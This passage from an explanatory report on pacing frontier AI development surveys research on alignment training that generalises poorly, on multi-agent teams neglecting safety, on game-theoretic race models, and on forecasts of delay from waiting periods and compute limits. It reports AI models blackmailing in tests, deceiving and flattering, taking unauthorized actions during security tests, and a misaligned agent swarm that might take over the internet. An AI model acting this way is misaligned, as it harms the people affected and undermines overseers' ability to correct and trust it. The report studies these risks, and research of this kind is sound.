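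Kutasov and colleagues then looked for training that would carry over to new situations. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs across three fictional dilemmas. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

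They also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens (words or word-pieces) of these conversations worked about as well on the dilemmas as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The conversations also helped more in a separate audit of many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on test-like examples had not reduced misbehavior in such audits.

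A developer can bring a model's rate of misbehaviour on a test close to zero without making the model much safer elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on examples that resembled a blackmail test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training. Developers who train a model on the failures from one stage therefore need different tests before the next stage, or they may only be measuring how well the model has learned the old tests.

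*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more reason for hope. In its experiments, AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people had already identified and learned to measure all ten failures, and the failures that staged deployment is supposed to reveal are often new.

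*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models could end up with different values after the same alignment training if they had first been trained on different texts about how they should behave. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method that worked on one model will work on its successor.

In December 2026, seven months after the work of Kutasov and colleagues appeared, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This was a general judgment, not a measured rate, but Anthropic had by then been using the broader methods on its released models for about a year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives similar evidence. The company traced unauthorized actions by its models during security tests partly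 to two bad tendencies that it had described in reports on earlier models but had not managed to remove.

### From one agent to a team

Companies usually test a model as a single agent but increasingly use several copies together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They repeated this with five Claude models, usually running each combination about 30 times.

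In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

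(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents had to choose between safety and cost. In a second task, they wrote a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than single agents using the same model.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
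| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Tests of single agents would have missed these differences. Testing a team on one task would not have been enough either, because Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task.

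Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the work, tested the finished program less often, and did less about problems they noticed. Differences in whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task. They accounted for only 16 percent in the news task, so something else must have mattered more there.

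Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This brought most teams close to the level of a single agent. A developer could do the same, provided it tested teams before relying on them. It is unclear how often such teams would cause harm in ordinary work, because the researchers tested only Claude models, on tasks chosen to make safety and business goals conflict.

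### Models more capable than those tested

In all these experiments, researchers could compare their predictions with later behaviour because no catastrophe happened in between. None of the models they tested could have taken over, so the experiments cannot show whether behaviour would change in the first system that could.

The tested steps in capability were also fairly small. Jones and colleagues used the same model throughout and only increased the number of queries. Williams and colleagues compared successive models in one series, and cautioned that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and had no systematic evidence of how their methods scale. The team experiments show no clear trend to extrapolate, because the gap grew with capability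 in one task but not in the other.

Some researchers therefore separate their opinion of today's models from their expectations of later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI. The essay presents this figure as a guess, and experiments on much weaker models cannot narrow it very far.

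## Game theory of careful and hasty developers

No experiment can yet show how dangerous a developer's next model will be, so every company has to act on its own estimate. Without rivals, a company could slow down whenever that estimate got too high, but in a race it has to consider that someone else may then finish first and that the catastrophe it feared may happen anyway.

Game theory is the study of choices like this, in which the best action depends on what others do. Economists and philosophers have used it to work out how great the danger must seem before restraint is in a developer's own interest. Their models leave out most of what happens in real companies and use mostly assumed numbers, but they show what that threshold depends on.

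### Two developers and one prize

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers are racing to build a superintelligent system. Each values winning with a safe system at 1, losing to a rival whose system turns out safe at 0.2, and a catastrophe at 0. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and the risk is 10 percent if the winner worked carefully and *r* if it worked hastily. A hasty developer beats a careful one 90 percent of the time, and two developers who work the same way are equally likely to win.

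A developer can then expect:

- 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54 if both are careful
- 0.6(1 − *r*) if both are hasty
- 0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.018 if it is hasty and its rival careful
- 0.09 + 0.18(1 − *r*) if it is careful and its rival hasty

At *r* = 0.3 the values are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 0.54 | 0.216 |
| Developer is hasty | 0.648 | 0.42 |

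Each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 0.42 each, although each would have got 0.54 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the developers rush even though both know that haste triples the risk of catastrophe.

Haste is the best reply to a careful rival until *r* reaches 0.42, where 0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.018 equals 0.54. It is the best reply to a hasty rival until *r* reaches about 0.79. Between those values, the developers are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other. Above 0.79, each does best by being careful, whatever the other does.

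These boundaries depend on how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing. If the developers value it at −1 instead of 0, the assurance game begins at *r* = 0.26 and ends at about 0.65. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about a choice between building superintelligence and not building it at all. If winning is worth *W* and catastrophe costs *D*, a developer whose rival has paused should also pause once the probability of catastrophe exceeds

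*W*/(*W* + *D*).

Racing breaks even at a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, at 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), people who argue for racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, but they overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how racing makes opponents race.

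A cautious leader may not stop a developer that is behind from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. When one state is ahead and catastrophe seems moderately bad, the leader may do best to pause while the other still races, because the leader's pause gives it a small chance to overtake. People seem to react similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), players chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind.

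### Why greater danger may not deter

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even great danger may not make developers careful, whereas in these models it eventually does. In his model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both developers equally, whoever causes it. A developer deciding whether to deploy compares moving now with letting its rival move first. The loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so only the prize affects the decision. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't slow either developer down, and it widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

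Tan also expects smaller disasters to make no difference, because the prize remains just as large afterward. If he is right, the failures that staged deployment reveals could frighten every developer without changing the race.

The two-developer example shows when this argument works. At *r* = 0.5, a developer facing a hasty rival can lower the total risk of catastrophe only from 50 to 46 percent by being careful, so the danger nearly cancels out of its decision, as Tan says. If the rival is careful, being careful lowers the risk from 46 to 10 percent, and the danger matters much more to the decision. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which restraint can be stable when the expected cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Developers in their model choose before the race begins, while those in Tan's assume that the opponent is already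 accelerating. Fear of AI can therefore lead to restraint or to haste, depending on what a developer expects its rivals to do.

### Trust and verification

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a formula for how much a developer must trust its rival before restraint makes sense. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, a developer should be careful when

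*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

A developer gets *a* if both developers are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only its rival is careful, and *d* if both are hasty. In the two-developer example at *r* = 0.5, *a* is 0.54, *b* is 0.18, *c* is 0.468 and *d* is 0.3, so a developer needs to be at least 62.5 percent sure that its rival will be careful for being careful to be at least as good as being hasty. This threshold is 84 percent at *r* = 0.45 and 12.5 percent at *r* = 0.7.

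Verification therefore matters most between 0.42 and 0.79. Below that range, a developer would not hold back even with proof that its rival is careful, while above it no proof is needed. Within the range, each developer wants to keep a promise of restraint as long as it believes the other is keeping it too. Inspectors would have to convince each developer that the other is keeping the promise, but they would not have to threaten punishment.

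The formula also implies that developers cooperate more readily if they gain more from shared restraint, lose less by being the only careful one, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or lose more from mutual haste. Askell and colleagues add that cooperation is easier when the same companies face the same choice many times, because each can build trust early and has to fear retaliation later. Staged deployment could repeat the choice at every stage, letting rivals see one another hold back. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single decision. They also note that a company might break an agreement unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of neglecting safety.

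A more detailed model has the same three ranges. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of their top speed, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If λ measures the danger of racing, then:

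- Racing is stable and lasting restraint is not when λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β).
- Both racing and pacing are stable when λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.
- Pacing is stable and racing is not when λ > (1 − *g*)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one example with λ = 0.9, a leader's expected payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down for a while against a rival that never will, and 0.3448 if it races. This small difference keeps the leader from slowing down first, even though both firms would be better off pacing.

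Restraint might make up for slow progress on alignment, but slow progress also weakens the incentive for restraint, because both boundaries contain the factor 1 − *g*. If safety advances at only a twentieth of the firms' top speed, the boundaries rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and racing becomes the only outcome at a constant danger of 0.9, which previously allowed pacing. Firms may also start too late. If safety is already far behind, the leader races forever even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

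Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide a new model for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement can use this time to build a lead that its rival never closes. In the middle range, pacing can last only if the hidden period is short enough. With the profit rates above, a discount rate of 3 and constant danger, their formula gives a maximum hidden period about seven times as long at λ = 0.9 as at λ = 0.6. Embedded evaluators who report on internal models would shorten the hidden period.

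Staged deployment can have the opposite effect, because the longer a developer keeps a model inside the company, the longer its rivals are unsure what it is doing. They may be unable to tell a careful delay from a secret attempt to get ahead. This version of the game-theoretic model also leaves out the risks of internal use, since it counts only the danger from deployed systems.

An earlier paper by the same two economists models a race in which a firm that stops can never start again. The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both men were describing the preferences of players in an assurance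 game, although their public statements are weak evidence of what their companies would do.

In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm can rationally stop first if its rival will notice quickly and stop too. If the rival would notice too slowly, both firms may race until disaster. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is reckless and would never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are sensible. The chance that two sensible firms race forever becomes very small when trust is high.

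Faster detection does not always help. At intermediate levels of trust, it can tempt each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop, which destroys an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. Timing matters in a similar way for agreements between countries, which hold only while each side still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

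### The most optimistic developer

Now suppose the developers disagree about the risk, and one thinks *r* is 0.6 while the other thinks it is 0.3. The less worried developer rushes whatever its rival does. The more worried developer would be careful if its rival were careful too, but against a hasty rival it expects a payoff of 0.24 from rushing and 0.162 from taking care, so it also rushes.

The worried developer would hold back against a hasty rival only if it put *r* above 0.79. If *r* really is 0.8, its restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 80 to 73 percent, because the rival still wins nine times out of ten.

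An industry with more developers is more likely to contain an optimist. Suppose restraint requires every developer to judge that *r* is above 0.42, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of reaching that judgment. Two developers would both hold back 64 percent of the time, but five would all hold back only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Real developers read much of the same research, so their judgments are not independent, but the one with the lowest estimate still matters most, and it may be the one that has made the largest mistake.

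Askell and colleagues describe how one company's low estimate of the risks affects the rest of an industry. A less cautious company sees little harm in exploiting its rivals' restraint. More cautious companies expect this, and they also fear what the less cautious one would do with a lead. The first remedy Askell and colleagues propose is to correct mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far the companies' interests conflict. Evidence from early deployment could help if developers shared it, but it would have to persuade the company least willing to accept it.

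Developers may also disagree about whose haste is more dangerous. Suppose a company believes that its own hasty work carries a 30 percent risk and its rival's a 60 percent risk. It gains 0.228 by rushing against a hasty rival, compared with 0.204 if it thought both risks were 30 percent. The company meets the first of the four conditions, sincere belief in the danger, but its fear of the rival gives it more reason to rush.

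### How many teams, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which developers choose how careful to be, not only whether to be careful. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

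A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, sets how much skill affects a team's chance of winning compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill.

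They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. At equilibrium the two effects balance:

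*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the result is

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1,

so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends only on its lead Δ over the second team:

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1.

If the leader chose any more safety than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake it. The most capable team wins in all three cases, so competition affects how dangerous the winning AI is but not who builds it.

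The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

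The teams in the model are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. This is weaker evidence against verification than it seems, because the teams choose their level of safety once, cannot respond to one another, and learn only how close their rivals are, not how carefully they are working. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but it may have a reason to slow down if it learns that the rival has done so. Outside inspection could reveal both how capable developers are and how carefully they work, so it matters what inspectors publish as well as how much they see.

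Armstrong and colleagues simply subtract safety from capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes the trade-off in more detail. A developer divides its resources, such as computing power, between performance and safety, and safety may become more expensive as performance improves. The relation has the form

*s* ∝ *X*^α · *p*^(−θ),

where *X* is what the developer spends on safety, *p* is the system's performance, α measures how well spending buys safety, and θ measures how much extra performance costs in safety. If α and θ are both 0.5, a system with four times the performance is only half as safe for the same spending, and the developer has to spend four times as much on safety to make up for it. A company could therefore increase its safety budget every year and still become less safe.

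*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms puts more of the total into speed and makes disaster more likely. Once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach AGI.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule on speed could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI better than top human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each company puts into capability research, set at the level best for the companies together, would stretch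 the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. Raising the share of computing power each company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, while leaving the companies free to race, would cut the risk only to 53.6 percent. One company slowing down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he chose the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce that speed. The large benefit of the rule also depends on his assumption that safety research keeps making progress. The longer period would be much less useful if extra months of work didn't help solve alignment.

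### Changing what winners and losers get

Making losing less bad can change the game even if developers see the same danger as before. If losing is worth 0.7 instead of 0.2 in the two-developer example, then at *r* = 0.3 a developer facing a careful rival gets 0.765 by being careful and 0.693 by rushing. Facing a hasty rival, it gets 0.531 by being careful and 0.595 by rushing. Each developer now does best by matching its rival, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. Being careful is the better choice for a developer that is more than about 47 percent sure its rival will be careful too.

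Companies could make losing the race less painful through a windfall clause, a promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyzes such promises with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which sharing the prize has much the same effect as lowering enmity. Tan also finds that with enough sharing, developers would no longer deploy at an expected loss. But the losers have to believe that the winner will pay, and it might be hard to hold a company with a superintelligent system to a contract.

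Tan's other remedy is to make a developer pay for any catastrophe it causes. The payment would then count on only one side of the comparison, so it would not cancel out. He concedes that nobody could collect it after an existential disaster, but he still expects the threat to deter developers because they cannot know in advance whether a failure would be that severe. This argument seems more convincing for disasters that leave courts in place than for those that would kill everyone.

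In Gan's main scenario, removing the contest for the prize would close more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and following a common rule, or 65 percent on average across different orders of removing the causes of racing. He shows that developers would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it reaches foreign rivals who have agreed to nothing. Staged deployment is meant to control who can build a dangerous system, and publication would make that hard for any developer to do.

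### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the "Race to the Top", Anthropic's theory of how competition could reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

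In the two-developer example, this amounts to a reward for being careful. At *r* = 0.3, a reward above 0.108 would make care the best reply to a careful rival, and one above 0.204 would make it the best choice whatever the rival did. Skilled researchers are scarce, so their preferences could plausibly be worth a lot to a company. But recruits and customers can only reward what they can see, so a published safety report may impress them more than a slower training run that outsiders don't know about.

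Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought that by September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable rival. Customers can thus favor a company for looking careful but still leave if its models come late. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not occasional decisions to slow down.

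Amodei acknowledges a tension in his theory. A leading company has more power to raise other developers' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and he believes its record supports the strategy overall.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is running two races, one toward responsible practices and one toward superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. Since Amodei admits a company can also set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees less need to lead. He also considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate", so even a rival that fully matched it would not be safe enough.

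Mowshowitz in effect disputes the 10 percent risk that the two-developer example assigns to careful work. If the industry's best practices still left a 30 percent risk, two careful developers would get 0.42 each, the same as when both rush at *r* = 0.3. The race to the top would then have changed how the companies behave without making anyone safer.

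## Wargames and forecasting models of delay

Developers in a game-theoretic model know what each outcome is worth to them and choose accordingly. Company and government leaders also have to bargain, guess what their rivals are hiding and react to unexpected events. Researchers have tried to capture some of this with wargames in which people act out an AI race. Others have built computer models that estimate only how much later dangerous AI would arrive if developers held back.

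### Races with human players

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the United States, China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years described several recurring patterns. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. National and corporate interests were hard to reconcile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete.

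These are the facilitators' impressions, so they are weak evidence of how often restraint would last in reality. They do point to a problem that the two-developer example leaves out. A government can promise restraint on behalf of companies that never agreed to it, or refuse to allow restraint that a company has promised.

The AI Futures Project runs its own exercises, in which one player acts as the AI and draws its goals at random, so the AI may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two. One participant compared two of these games. In the first, an unusually competent US government that took the danger seriously led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the competent and worried one, the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily. The participant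 thought that China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games are far too few to settle that, but in both a powerful government took the danger seriously, and the humans won only when that government could get the others to stop.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings, based on wargames, trends and expert feedback. In one ending, the leading company keeps racing and a misaligned AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its AI in a form that people can monitor. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this second ending after finishing the first, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. It therefore illustrates how a slowdown might work but isn't evidence that a slowdown would work.

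Some exercises begin after prevention has failed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the research organization RAND ran four times with the same AI crisis. Players acted as senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response. Such a game can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but it doesn't test whether developers would choose to delay.

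Role-play is good for finding moves that a planner had not thought of, but it is a poor way to estimate probabilities because the players face no real consequences. Some may be reckless for fun, while others may be unusually careful because they know the exercise is about the dangers of AI. The designers also decide how hard alignment is. If the rules let a few extra turns of safety research solve it, players who pause will tend to win, and the game will seem to show that pausing works.

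Controlled experiments, such as Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment on players who fell behind, avoid some of these problems by changing one thing at a time. But the race in that experiment was highly simplified, and the players were not running companies.

### How much time a waiting period buys

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. In December 2026, Lifland used it to estimate how much Amodei's proposals would delay two milestones: an AI system that matches the best humans at AI research and can fully automate that research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

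Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the same takeoff model to superintelligence, an even later milestone. The table gives the estimated delays.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
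|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and he stressed how uncertain they are. For the longer wait, he also assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model, which he called generous. Gould and Bostock's results fit well with his, but any error in the takeoff model would affect both.

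These delays are fairly short because research carries on during the wait. Staff keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. A much simpler model than the AI Futures Project's shows how the delay builds up. Let *x* be the capability of a company's newest model, and suppose that research speed is proportional to the capability of the model doing the research. If the company has to wait *L* days before using each new model, then

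d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*(*t* − *L*).

Capability still grows exponentially, but its growth rate *s* is now lower than *k*, because

*s* = *k* · e^(−*sL*).

Suppose capability would double every 90 days without a waiting period. It would double about every 99 days with a 14-day wait and about every 125 days with a 60-day wait. The company loses some time at every doubling, so later milestones slip further than earlier ones, as in the table.

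Longer waits delay superintelligence more in total but less per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays it by about 2.6 days per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1. This is because a long wait slows progress, so a model of a given age is less out of date.

The AI Futures Project has also considered a much longer wait. One idea in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) was to allow AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. In the simple model, that would lengthen the doubling time from 90 days to about 215.

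Delaying a training run has a much smaller effect. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, but did not stop its research. Lifland estimated that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true delay was slightly longer. During those six weeks, researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they have, and the postponed run can then start with the improved methods. If the new model would have made research 7 percent faster, working without it for six weeks costs

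42 × (1 − 1/1.07) ≈ 2.7 days

of research. The 7 percent is only an illustration, but it shows how a six-week postponement can shrink to a few days. The company also loses this time only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model.

Even a short wait may be worthwhile if the developer uses it for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed, perhaps 10 days at first and eventually 90. Training could continue in the meantime. If the rule blocked training too, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and their methods would still keep improving, which could produce a larger jump later.

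That design would make internal deployment a stage with a fixed minimum length. But the post warns that more capable models are starting to have problems that are hard to find quickly, such as those involving swarms of agents, very long tasks or memory. And because training continues, the company will have a newer version by the time it finishes testing the old one.

### A year or two, or many years

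Whether such delays are enough depends on how long alignment takes. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would provide about a third of a year, and concluded that Amodei's proposals would not give the extra year or two he hoped for.

A two-month delay could still matter a good deal if the danger is close. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. Two more months would extend that period substantially, but would do much less for researchers still trying to work out how to align a superintelligent system.

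Lifland wanted many years of slowdown and did not believe that anyone was a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei pointed to how much researchers can learn from current models, while Lifland pointed to how far they still are from a solution they could trust. Neither man based his estimate on a measured rate of progress.

They may also aim for different levels of safety. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent and each extra year of work halves it. Two years would bring it down to 10 percent, but getting it below 1 percent would take more than five. Two people could agree on how fast alignment research advances and still disagree about how long to slow down, because one would accept a much higher risk.

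### Limits on computing power or on releases

The AI Futures Project would rather slow research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 percent, while raising the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent and the share for other research, including safety, from 4 to 11 percent.

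They roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid growth in capability they expect from recursive self-improvement) by about a year. They think this would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to set up something more lasting.

A formula for research output helps explain why the limit has such a large effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one in which

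software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labor includes the work of both people and AIs. If a company cut its research computing power from 64 to 15 percent of the total and kept the same labor, progress would fall to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52 percent of its former speed. The AIs that do research also need computing power, however. If they did all the work and their number fell in proportion, progress would drop to about 23 percent. A waiting period affects only the labor term, and only the part of it that comes from AI.

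Tadepalli examined METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research. He argued that a company with faster researchers will also give them more computing power for experiments. When he accounted for that growth in computing power, AI's share fell below half, and he took this as a reason to regulate research computing power.

A limit set as a percentage of a company's computing power weakens as the company grows. If its total computing power doubled every year, after about two years the permitted 15 percent would be as much as the original 64 percent. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) found compute limits about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They thought the limits would slow progress immediately, while waiting periods would do more in the long run, and they would combine the two if politics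 allowed it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic preferred to block internal deployment.

Amodei has also supported blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, which is close to the usual idea of staged deployment. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's objections to relying on such decisions.

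One objection, similar to METR's, is that blocking a dangerous release doesn't prevent other dangers, such as the theft of research discoveries that others could use to build harmful AI. A decision made at the threshold may also come too late. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought.

His other main objection applies even if the timing is right. He argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgment, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects that companies would then carry on dangerously, with official approval. If alignment stays hard, this is a serious problem for staged deployment, because developers would lack the evidence needed to approve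 the late steps. Auditors could refuse to approve anything, but that would amount to a halt.

Compute limits avoid this problem because nobody has to judge whether a particular model is safe. For the same reason, they slow a careful company as much as a careless one. The limits also depend on separating capability research from other research, and Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research. They would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. A strict limit could therefore hold back some alignment research, since experiments on training a well-behaved model often help to train a capable one.

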